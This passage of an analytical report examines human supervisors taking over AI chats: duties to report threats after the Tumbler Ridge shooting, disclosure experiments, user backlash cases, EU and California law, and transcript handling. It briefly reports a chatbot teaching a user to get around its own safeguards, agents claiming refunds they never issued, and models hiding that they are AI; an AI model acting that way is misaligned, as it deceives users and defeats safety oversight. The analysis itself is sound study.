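On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in a shooting at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that an investigation found the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT. The province is now suing OpenAI in California. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that the company had flagged the conversations but failed to warn the police.

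If the allegation is correct, the detector worked and the failure came in deciding how to respond to the alert. The strongest argument for a duty to report is that a company that has flagged a threat knows something the police don't, and the police can check whether the person has weapons or a history of violence. Many people can die if a single threat goes unreported, so even a low probability of violence may justify a call.

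However, people who plan mass shootings are far rarer than people at risk of suicide. If 10 of 100,000 conversations contained a real threat, the detector described above would find nine or ten of them but also raise about 2,000 false alarms. A rule to report every alarm would send the police large numbers of reports about fiction, jokes and outbursts. It would also send officers to the homes of people who had done nothing wrong, and might lead others to hide their intentions. A conversation that stands out in hindsight may not have stood out among thousands of others at the time.

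These objections to automatic reporting are much weaker once a trained reviewer has read the conversation and found a specific target, a plan and the means to carry it out. An operator can write those criteria down in advance, require a second reviewer to confirm any decision not to report, and record the reasons for that decision. The second reviewer matters because nobody outside the company would learn of a wrong decision until someone was hurt.

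*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist who published some of the conversations found that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. An AI that keeps helping after an alarm can make the danger worse while a reviewer is still reading, so for threats of violence the operator should interrupt the AI's help at once, even if deciding whether to tell the police takes longer.

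The way OpenAI's staff weighed the case is still disputed. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that it is challenging the order. Other operators would learn most from knowing what the reviewers saw, what rule they applied, and how many similar conversations they had flagged that led to nothing.

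## Whether to tell the user that a person has stepped in

An operator can give users up-front notice, step-in notice, both, or neither. With up-front notice, users know before they write anything that a person may read it, but they can't tell later whether a person is answering. With step-in notice, they know when a person has taken over, but they find out too late to change what they have already written, which the supervisor can now read. Giving both notices solves both problems. If the operator gives neither, users have no reason to think that anyone but the AI is answering.

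### Four policies on one chatbot

In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) tested all four policies on customers of a multinational telecoms company. The company's website had a chatbot that introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot" and tried to match each message to a known type of request. If its confidence in the match was above 0.95, it sent a prepared answer. Otherwise the message went to an employee, who could approve the chatbot's best guess, edit it or write a new answer. Before the experiment, the chatbot did not tell customers about these employees.

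Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. For customers with up-front notice, the chatbot's greeting ended by saying that if it didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer". Each time an employee had to step in, customers with step-in notice got a message asking them to wait a moment and saying that the chatbot didn't know the answer and would "pass it on to my human colleague who will give you an answer shortly". Customers without step-in notice saw only "One moment, please. Currently looking for an answer to your question". Employees stepped in during 60.8% of all chats.

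| Policy | Customers | Words per customer message | Human replies per chat | Staff minutes per chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent takeover | 2,179 | 7.12 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Up-front notice | 2,326 | 8.75 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Step-in notice | 2,110 | 7.21 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Both notices | 2,351 | 8.90 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

Gnewuch and colleagues found that both notices made customers write more as they would to a person. They scored this style by message length, sentence complexity, and the share of small grammatical words such as "the" and "because", which people leave out when they type keywords. The standardised effect on the score was 0.143 for up-front notice and 0.066 for step-in notice. A more human style was associated with more work for employees (0.380), measured by how often they replied, how long they took, and how much they wrote themselves. The chatbot could match "wrong bill" to a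 known request more easily than a full paragraph about the same bill.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that this extra work raised the cost of human involvement by 38% with step-in notice alone and by 70% with both. The number of human replies per chat rose by the same percentages. If takeovers rose by 38% in the earlier staffing example, from 60 an hour to 83, they would fully occupy about eleven supervisors instead of eight.

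Writing style probably explains only part of the extra work. Customers who were notified only when an employee stepped in wrote barely longer messages than the silent group, yet employees sent them 38% more replies. The notice could affect only the messages that came after it, and 38.5% of the customers assigned to it never saw it because no employee stepped in. The main statistical model assumes that the notices affect workload only through style, so it would miss a more direct effect, such as customers asking more questions once they know a person is there. The researchers also didn't randomise style, and a customer with a complicated problem is likely to write at length and to need a person.

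The group sizes are another reason for doubt. The two groups with up-front notice together contain 4,677 customers and the other two 4,289, a gap that equal random assignment would almost never produce. One possible explanation is that the researchers counted only customers who wrote something, and the greeting encouraged some to write who would otherwise have closed the window. The groups would then differ in the kinds of customers they included as well as in the notice they got.

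Employees solved customers' problems about equally well under all four policies, so the extra staff time had no visible benefit for customers. Chats were about a minute longer with either notice. Up-front notice made customers more likely to ask for an employee, though 96.7% of all chats contained no such request. It also made customers' tone slightly more negative, perhaps because they felt freer to complain to a person or resented dealing with a chatbot when they knew people were available.

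### The wish to make a good impression

Gnewuch and colleagues then ran an online experiment to find out why the notices changed how people wrote. They asked 288 participants to query an unexpectedly high bill using what they described as a telecoms company's new service platform. No employee took part. In the groups that received a step-in notice, the chatbot announced a human colleague and then paused for 50 seconds before its next message, about as long as employees had taken in the first experiment.

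Afterwards, participants rated their concern about the impression they were making on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.74 in the silent group and between 3.51 and 3.66 in the other three. More concerned participants wrote in a more human style, and concern statistically accounted for all of the effect of up-front notice and part of the effect of step-in notice. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because participants rated their concern only after the chat, and having just written a careful message may lead someone to report more concern.

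The participants also rated how strongly they believed that an employee had been involved. Their ratings averaged 2.01 out of 7 in the silent group, 3.50 with up-front notice and 5.36 with step-in notice. Up-front notice alone therefore left people unsure, while step-in notice persuaded most of them even though it was false. Users can't check such a notice, so they depend on the operator to send it only when a person has joined.

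These results may not hold for current AI agents. The telecoms chatbot predates services built on language models, which handle full sentences well and may do better with a paragraph than with two keywords. Gnewuch and colleagues expected the effect of style on workload to fade as the technology improved, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a language model. Users could well still worry about the impression they make and ask for a person, because neither depends on how well the software processes language.

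The employees also took over for only one message at a time, after which the chatbot resumed, and some of their answers were suggestions from the chatbot. A single takeover that lasts to the end of the chat could have different effects. Trust was not a main outcome of either experiment, so neither shows whether telling users about a takeover makes them trust the service more or less.

### How labels change what users feel

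Most experiments on disclosure test the reverse case, in which users learn that a bot is answering. This disclosure often hurts the operator. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Response rates fell by about 11% when the voice chatbot disclosed that it was a bot.

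The effect of disclosure on trust may depend on how the conversation has gone. In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt showed 398 people a chat in which "Leon" handled a customer's change of address for an electricity contract. At the end, half of them learned that Leon was a chatbot. When Leon had succeeded and failure would have raised the customer's bill, disclosure lowered trust from 6.56 to 6.10 out of 7. When Leon had failed at a routine version of the task, disclosure raised trust from 3.55 to 4.06. Participants rated a chatbot that failed as no more competent than a person who failed, but they rated its integrity and benevolence higher.

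Takeovers often follow a failure by the AI, so this is mild evidence that honesty at that point does no harm. The evidence is mild because the difference between the successful and failed chats could be due to chance (p = 0.104) and participants only read the chats. Participants also learned that an AI had been answering, which explained the poor service, while a user who is told that a person has stepped in already knows about the AI.

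In emotional conversations, labelling a message as human or AI can change how much it comforts the reader. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were told a person had written them, mainly when the replies expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply also found it less empathic.

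*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) gives a possible reason. Almost all its interviewees regarded AI empathy as a simulation, and most said human empathy differs mainly because people share the other person's feelings and care about them. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the field, concludes that readers rate AI-written text as more empathic than human text, but rate any text lower if they think an AI wrote it.

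*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a much weaker effect. In its first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. AI-written advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for overall quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, but this difference was too uncertain to meet the researchers' standard of evidence. The actual author mattered more. Across all labels, AI-written advice averaged 4.02 and human-written advice 3.58.

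The two sets of results may differ because Rubin's participants were reading replies about their own troubles, while Festor's were judging advice meant for someone else. A user in a live chat is in the same position as Rubin's participants, so a distressed user may feel less cared for if a supervisor takes over silently than if they knew a person was writing. A supervisor who announces the takeover but then sends AI drafts may lose the same benefit if the user notices. None of these experiments changed the author partway through a conversation, so the size of the effect in a takeover is unknown.

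### The arguments for telling and for silence

The clearest reasons to tell users are consent and privacy. Someone who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about an embarrassing rash may accept that software will process the message, but not that a staff member will read it. Users can decide whether to share such details only if they are told before they write. The notice should cover reading as well as replying, because supervisors who monitor chats read many that they never take over.

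Many users will miss the notice, though. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on political persuasion in which 79.1% of participants correctly recalled a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them. About a fifth of users might similarly overlook a line about staff. In the same experiment, 98% of participants who saw no AI label still knew they had been talking to an AI. Users are therefore more likely to need to be told about the staff than about the AI, although the law may require an operator to disclose both. A notice also gives users little real choice if the chat is the only way to reach the company. In that case, the operator should offer another channel or restrict who can read sensitive chats.

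Users may also want to know whether a promise came from the AI or a person because, although the operator has to answer for both, the two can fail in different ways. The AI may report a refund that it never issued, as some of the agents in Advani's tests did, so a user who knows that an AI wrote the message has reason to check. If a supervisor makes an exception to the refund policy, the customer may later have to tell another employee who agreed to it, and giving the supervisor's name and the time will help much more than saying that the chatbot agreed.

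Keeping a conversation continuous doesn't justify hiding a lasting takeover, because a short label beside the supervisor's name can reveal it without interrupting the conversation. An operator can argue that a customer who wants a refund may not care who provides it, and that an announcement interrupts them with a fact about the company's staffing. This is a fair objection to long notices, and to repeating a notice every time an employee approves a single answer. Users mostly want continuity so that they don't have to repeat themselves, and a good briefing for the supervisor spares them that whether or not they know about the change.

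Embarrassment is a more serious point. Gnewuch and colleagues cite interviews in which people found it easier to ask a chatbot naive questions because they didn't feel judged. Both notices can take that comfort away, and a patient who becomes less candid may get worse advice. But a silent takeover leads the user to confide unknowingly in the person they wanted to avoid. The more embarrassing the subject, the stronger the user's interest in knowing who is reading. An operator that wants candour can let users continue with the AI alone when that is safe, and make sure that staff don't read those chats.

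The third argument for silence is that a supervisor may have only minutes to act when someone is in danger. But giving notice takes almost no time, because the supervisor can introduce themselves in the same message as the first question. A bigger risk is that a suicidal user will leave on learning that a person has joined, and evidence from crisis lines can't establish how often this would happen. Still, a supervisor is unlikely to gain much by hiding. They will soon have to ask where the user is and who is with them, and a user who realises mid-crisis that the "AI" is a person has reason to distrust every later question. Telling the user at the start reduces the shock. When a user threatens someone else, the operator may have good reason not to reveal that it has called the police, but whether to pretend that an AI is writing is a separate decision.

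Not telling customers also costs less, at least by the telecoms figures, partly because customers don't ask for help they don't know exists. But most participants in the online experiment wanted to know about human involvement, and some said they would feel fooled and lose trust in the company if they later found out it had kept this from them. Their answers weigh against any claim by an operator that customers lose nothing by not being told, even though the notices didn't improve the solutions customers got.

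### When users find out

Those answers are predictions of how people would feel. Real cases of discovery provide evidence of how people reacted, although none of the best-known cases is the kind of takeover an operator would run.

In January 2023, Rob Morris, a founder of the peer support service Koko, said on Twitter that the company had used the language model GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Users supporting others could have the AI draft a message, then edit, send or reject it. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, these users sent 30,000 such messages, and recipients rated them higher than messages that people had written alone. Morris tweeted that the approach failed "once people learned" that a machine had helped write the messages.

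Readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users and that they no longer felt comforted once they found out. Morris then told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, that the company explained the AI's role when users joined, and that each message included a note about the bot's part in it. But Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports that users don't seem to have been alerted up front.

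If Morris's account is right, the Koko case provides no data on how users feel when they discover something they weren't told. It does show that the public will react angrily to apparent secrecy in mental health care, and that an operator needs records of what it told users and when. The medical ethicist Art Caplan, quoted in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, considered Koko's approach an ideal way to set back the use of AI in mental health. The case is only indirect evidence about takeovers, because at Koko an AI was helping people behind the scenes, whereas in a takeover a person replaces the AI.

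Selling a product as AI while hidden staff do much of the work is closer to a silent takeover. Gnewuch and colleagues mention press criticism of this "pseudo-AI" as a warning to companies that conceal human involvement. Critics object partly because the seller exaggerated its technology, which an operator whose staff step into one chat in a hundred does not do. But the two practices differ only in degree, because calling a service simply an AI becomes more misleading the more often staff answer. The telecoms chatbot called itself automated, yet employees stepped in during most of the chats in the experiment.

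OpenAI has switched the model answering a user partway through a ChatGPT conversation, though no staff were involved. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different type of model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. After users noticed the switches and protested later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a system that could switch models for single messages on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

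OpenAI had therefore given some advance notice, but in a blog post that many users would never see. The Decoder points out that the system also covered more than the "acute distress" mentioned in that post. Answering truthfully when asked was no substitute for telling users at the time of the switch, because only those who already suspected one would ask. Some users may have seen a label after the switch. One wrote in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that replies carried a line naming GPT-5 while the menu still showed GPT-4o, the model they had picked. Another, in *Complaints about secretly switching models*, was willing to accept the new model but claimed a right to know "who I'm talking to".

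Better notice would not have satisfied everyone. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that paying users were also angry because they couldn't turn the switching off. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from a campaign to keep GPT-4o and could classify the content of 57,419. The main theme was OpenAI's response and users' trust in it in 15.3%, and changes such as routing and safety settings in 7.9%. Because the posts came from people who had joined a campaign, and most of the activity surrounded the removal and retirement of GPT-4o, they can't show how many ChatGPT users minded the switching or how much of the anger was about secrecy.

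The case does show that regular users can recognise a substitution from a change in tone. A customer who contacts a shop once a year has less to compare, so silent takeovers may go undetected for a long time. That weakens the argument for disclosure based on the harm of being found out, but not the arguments based on consent and privacy, because a user who can't detect a takeover depends entirely on the operator to disclose it.

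### Wording the notices

Both notices should be the default for any takeover in which a person will write to the user. Up-front notice should appear beside the box where the user types, and again if the conversation turns to something sensitive, since many users will have missed it. It could read:

> You're chatting with our AI assistant. Our staff may read this chat, and one of them may take over if the AI can't help or if we're worried about someone's safety. We'll tell you if a person takes over.

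The last sentence lets customers infer from the lack of a step-in notice that no person has stepped in, so the operator should include that sentence only if its software sends the notice automatically. To stop customers worrying about their writing style, Gnewuch and colleagues suggest telling them that staff don't mind being addressed like a robot. "Short messages are fine" is a plainer way to reassure them. The researchers also suggest limiting message length, which made sense for a chatbot that matched keywords but could deprive a language model of useful detail.

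If the user has to wait for a supervisor, the AI can announce the takeover before it happens:

> I've asked a member of staff to take over. The wait is about two minutes. You can add details here until they join.

Even with step-in notice, participants in the online experiment still thought of the one they were talking to as mostly a chatbot. The supervisor's messages should therefore carry a name and a label such as "staff", and the first one should make the change clear:

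> Hi, I'm Maria, a member of staff, and I've taken over from the AI. I've read your messages. You paid 653 and got 598 back. Is that right?

Supervisors shouldn't claim to have read the chat before they have. A supervisor who sends AI drafts should mention that too, for instance with "I use AI to help me write". When the user may be in danger, the introduction should be shorter and lead straight to the question that matters:

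> I'm Maria. I'm a person, not the AI, and I've read what you wrote about tonight. Are you safe right now?

Operators can easily forget to announce a hand-back, and the user will then credit the AI's next answer to the supervisor. It isn't enough to rely on the AI to identify itself if asked. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports that longer descriptions of a persona made models less likely to admit to being an AI. An instruction always to disclose this when asked helped the voice company Hume's models with typed questions, but made almost no difference with spoken ones. The software should therefore change the label back to "AI assistant" by itself, and on a phone line a recorded sentence can do the same. The supervisor's last message should cover what they settled, who will answer next, whether staff can still read the chat, and how to get a person back:

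> I've refunded the missing 55, and it should reach you by Friday. Our AI assistant will answer from here, but it can't change the refund. Staff may still read this chat. You can type "staff" if you'd like one of us back.

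## What the law requires

Most laws on AI conversations are meant to stop AI from passing as human, and they contain little about a person posing as the AI. An operator can therefore comply with all the chatbot rules below and still take over a conversation without telling the user. The rules that affect takeovers impose five duties: disclosing that an AI is answering, providing a person on request, being able to stop the system, responding to signs of self-harm, and getting consent before anyone else listens.

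### Saying that an AI is answering

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people to design the system so that those people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A shop that builds its own chat agent is a provider. If the shop uses a vendor's product under the vendor's name, the duty falls on the vendor. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

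Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to tell people they are talking to an AI. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant" without saying that it is an AI. Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier conversations, including complaints, health advice and exchanges with people in distress. The AI must also identify itself when someone asks or seems confused about what is answering. Taobao's emotional monitor, which detected such doubts, could prompt the AI to do so.

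The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission published them in English on 20 July, and by 5 November it had posted translations on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

California's governor signed AB 1609, a law on customer service chatbots, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California. These businesses may not represent a chatbot as a human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable customer would probably be misled. The disclosure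 must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a phone agent has to say it aloud. An older California law bars anyone, including smaller companies, from using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something.

A separate California law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* quotes its definition, which covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service. The operator must say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must always tell users it knows to be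 minors and, by default, remind them at least every three hours.

### Providing a person on request

AB 1609 also requires the business to offer a simple way to ask for a person in every customer service channel, at least during its regular business hours. An ordinary spoken request, typed command or menu choice has to work. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer to a human agent within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies that have a duty to advise patients can instead return a call within one business hour.

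The 15 minutes start when the customer makes the request, so time an AI spends collecting an order number first counts toward them. After the connection, the business must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and all waits together under an hour, including time in escalation queues. If a supervisor can't issue a refund and has to pass the customer on, the transfer creates a legal risk as well as annoying the customer.

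The 15-minute limit is loose for most operators. In the earlier staffing example, about 10% of customers would wait longer than that with nine supervisors, but only about 1% would with ten. The "good faith" requirement loosens the limit further, because an operator only needs commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance. A missed deadline isn't automatically a violation, but an operator that has never planned its staffing would struggle to justify the delay.

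The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. A thousand violations could cost almost $10 million, though the act doesn't specify whether each customer left waiting counts as a separate violation. Only public prosecutors can sue. GovBuddy's summary says the attorney general can write regulations, but the act grants no such power, so courts will probably have to settle the details.

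The exemptions matter to several kinds of operator:

- hospitals, for communications about care, appointments, billing and related administration
- telephone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules
- credit reporting agencies
- lines meant only for employees or other businesses
- services with a free option that customers can pay to upgrade
- failures caused by unforeseen events or emergencies, including IT and telecommunications outages

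The last of these could cover a sudden payment outage, but it would not cover a queue that is too long every Monday. The act also doesn't require a business to open a new channel, and the 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests sent by email, web form or voicemail.

In 2019, the EU Court of Justice held that consumer law did not oblige every trader to set up a phone line, as long as customers had some way to contact the trader quickly and communicate efficiently (C-649/17). A German consumer federation had brought the case against Amazon, whose German site offered a callback and an online chat but made its phone number hard to find. The ruling still matters for the requirement of quick and efficient contact, but since May 2022 EU law has required traders selling at a distance to give a phone number and an email address before the customer buys.

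Neither the ruling nor the amendment explicitly requires a person to answer. A customer could argue that communication isn't efficient when an AI agent keeps repeating that a refund has gone through, but the 2019 case did not involve an AI, so it doesn't settle this. Two other EU rules are more explicit. Since June 2026, consumers buying financial services at a distance have had a right to human intervention when the trader uses online tools such as chatbots, both before the contract and, in justified cases, after it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can generally demand human involvement in a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as being refused a loan.

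New York City's customer service rules are still a proposal, and they create no duties for operators unless the city adopts them.

### Being able to stop the system

Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest to requiring that a person be able to take over. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't require a person to continue the conversation after the system is halted.

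Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. It did not postpone Article 50(1). The only extension under Article 50 was for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, and it ended on 2 December 2026.

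An AI that answers questions about parcels is not high-risk, but one that decides whether someone gets a loan or a public benefit usually is, as is one that sorts emergency calls. A monitor can be high-risk even if the agent it watches is not. The act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses and defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice. A monitor that detects anger in a caller's tone could therefore need human oversight from December 2027, and Article 50(3) already requires the operator to tell callers about it. A monitor that only reads typed words does not meet the act's definition of emotion recognition.

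### Responding to signs of self-harm

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Operators must publish the protocol on their websites. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and include the number of referrals they made. New York State has imposed a similar duty on operators of AI companions since November 2025.

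Both laws require operators to give the hotline number, but neither requires a person to read the conversation, take it over or call for help. A user who suffers an actual injury from a violation of SB 243 can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That gives operators a reason to record when each referral appeared and whether it still appeared when a supervisor was writing.

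AB 1609 sets no requirements on self-harm, and SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service. If a shop's customer sends a suicidal message to such a bot, neither law governs how the operator handles it.

### Consent to someone else listening

The greatest legal risk in monitoring live phone calls may come from laws much older than AI. US federal law generally allows someone to listen to a call if one participant consents. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, requires everyone's consent to read or learn the contents of a message in transit (section 631) or to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation (section 632). People can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving a loss, so 10,000 unlawfully monitored calls could cost $50 million, far more than AB 1609's penalties.

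A participant can't eavesdrop on their own conversation, so these cases often depend on whether the listener counts as a participant. In *Kight v. CashCall* (2011), a California appeal court held that the law could apply to a lender whose supervisors had secretly monitored calls between borrowers and other employees. The lender argued that the company was one party and could not eavesdrop on itself. The court disagreed, reasoning that a borrower who knows that one employee is listening hasn't agreed to a second.

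*Kight* did not involve AI. An operator could try to distinguish the case by arguing that a supervisor who monitors an AI is the first employee on the call, not the second. The caller could reply that someone who believes they are talking only to a machine has even more reason to expect that nobody is listening. The caller's argument seems closer to the court's reasoning, which focused on what the caller knew. An operator can avoid the question by giving notice at the start of the call.

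Outside vendors create a separate legal risk. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies including Verizon and Home Depot sued Google over its call centre software. They alleged that its virtual agent answered first and that, after a human took over, the software kept listening to transcribe the call and suggest replies. Google argued that it was only a tool its clients used, like a tape recorder. A federal judge in California let the case proceed because Google allegedly could use the calls to improve its own AI, whether or not it had done so.

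Judges disagree about that test. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), another judge in the same district treated a vendor that recorded website visits only for its client as an extension of the client. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a customer who had phoned a Domino's restaurant alleged that the AI company taking the order used such calls to improve its own product. That allegation gave the claim more support under either approach, and the claim also survived a motion to dismiss. At this stage judges assume the allegations are true, so neither *Ambriz* nor *Taylor* established that a company had broken the law.

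Typed chats may carry less legal risk for operators. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled for a shoe company whose website chat ran on Salesforce software, because there was no evidence that Salesforce had read the messages in transit. The decision sets no precedent, and a claimant would have more evidence if a supervisor had read the messages live.

An operator in California should therefore tell callers, before they speak, that staff and outside companies may listen, and let them leave. Telling callers only that they're speaking to an AI doesn't disclose this, and could make a hidden listener harder to defend. Under the *Ambriz* test, whether the vendor counts as an outsider may depend on whether its contract bans it from using calls for its own purposes.

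### Whether any rule requires announcing a person

None of these rules requires the operator to tell users that a person has replaced the AI.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must users know that an AI is answering? | Must users know that a person has taken over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies | Yes, unless obvious | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |
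| EU ruling on quick contact | In force, partly overtaken by later law | No | No |
| AB 1609 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | If they would probably be misled | No |
| SB 243 | In force | If they would be misled, and always for known minors | No |
| California wiretap law | In force | No | No, but it can require consent to listening |

The Commission's guidelines come closest, since they cover services that mix AI and human replies. They require disclosure for each message an AI generated. If an operator labels each AI message and leaves the supervisor's unlabelled, users can work out who wrote what. But an operator that labels the whole chat as AI also meets the requirement, even though the label is wrong for the supervisor's messages. The guidelines also exempt AI drafts that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the user's main contact, so a supervisor who does this after a takeover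 need not label them.

The guidelines say that disclosure should help people calibrate their trust in the interaction, and a silent takeover undermines that aim. A court could use the aim to interpret an unclear provision. But Article 50(1) clearly refers to interacting with an AI system, so a court couldn't easily extend it to interacting with a person on the basis of that aim.

General consumer law leaves more room for a claim. EU law bans misleading statements about the main characteristics of a service when they are likely to change a consumer's decision, and US law similarly bans deceptive practices. A claim would be strongest against an operator that had advertised its service as fully automated or promised that no human reads the chats. GDPR also requires operators to tell people what they use personal data for, which would normally include monitoring by staff. A privacy notice can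 meet this requirement without any message at the moment of takeover.

### A shop chat and a companion app

Suppose a large retailer's chat is labeled "AI assistant", and a supervisor silently takes over to refund a California customer's missing $55. AB 1609 permits this, because the retailer hasn't represented a chatbot as a human. If the customer had asked for a person, the supervisor's arrival might count as a connection within 15 minutes. But the customer wouldn't know they had reached a person, and might ask again or complain to a prosecutor. The retailer would have to rely on its logs to show that it had complied.

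The law becomes stricter when the supervisor hands the conversation back to the AI. If she introduced herself as Maria and the AI resumes under that name, the retailer is representing a chatbot as a human, which AB 1609 forbids outright. In the EU, the AI's new messages also need disclosure, and the guidelines suggest spoken reminders when the AI's role changes during a call. An operator that never announces a takeover avoids the risk of presenting the AI as human, because the AI label stays up throughout. This gives a cautious retailer a small legal incentive to keep takeovers silent, unless its software can change the label reliably.

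Suppose a companion app user describes suicidal thoughts and a supervisor starts writing as the companion. SB 243 requires the crisis referral but not disclosure of the supervisor. The law may also have required the notice that the companion is not human, which stays on the screen while a human is writing. If the user is a minor and the three-hour reminder arrives during the takeover, the app will tell them they are talking to an AI when they aren't. The operator should suspend the reminder until the AI resumes.

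Other laws are more likely to apply to the companion app than to the shop. Its users may have disclosed details about their health or sex life, which GDPR gives special protection, and staff generally need explicit consent to use them. If the conversation is by voice, a hidden supervisor in California raises the same problem as in *Kight*, but the app's user has much more reason to expect privacy than a borrower phoning a lender. The app may also have promised that conversations are private. In each case the user would claim that a person listened or read without permission. That claim would not depend on the operator's failure to announce that the person had begun to reply.

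## How a takeover changes what the AI does next

An AI agent has no memory of a takeover beyond what the operator's software gives it. The language model continues a transcript that the software assembles for each reply, so its behaviour after the supervisor hands back the conversation depends on how the software recorded the supervisor's messages. The takeover affects other conversations only if the operator later changes the AI's instructions or trains it on what happened.

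### One promise recorded three ways

Suppose Maria, the supervisor in the refund chat, tells the customer she has refunded the missing 55 and it will arrive by Friday, then hands the conversation back to the AI. The customer asks which card the money will go to and says another order had the same fee. Chat models usually receive a transcript with separate places for the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the AI's replies, but none for a human colleague. The software can record Maria's message as one of the AI's replies, include it under her name, or leave it out.

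If the message appears as the AI's own reply, the AI will probably stand by the promise. Its likely error is to assume that it can do whatever Maria did. It may promise a refund of the second fee, which it has no authority to give, or make up an answer about the card because the transcript makes it look as if the AI made the payment.

If the message appears under Maria's name, the AI can explain that a member of staff refunded the 55 and offer to ask staff about the other order. Here, though, the software has to put Maria's words in a space meant for someone else, so the AI is more likely to mix up the speakers. It may read "I've refunded the 55" as a claim by the customer and ask for proof. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants in conversations with several people, reports that they misidentify speakers and attribute information to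 the wrong person. The label showing Maria's name also has to be somewhere customers can't write, or a customer could type a promise that looks like hers.

If the software leaves the message out, the AI sees only its own statement that the refund went through and a customer who expects more money. It may well repeat that nothing is owed, which would break the company's promise within minutes. If the AI has worked out the problem by then and can issue refunds, it may pay the 55 a second time.

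These errors are predictions based on how language models use transcripts, and the deployed systems described so far don't test them. In the Taobao experiment by Wang and colleagues, the workers finished the chats themselves. The telecoms chatbot resumed after each employee's answer, but it didn't continue from a transcript.

### Whether models notice someone else's words

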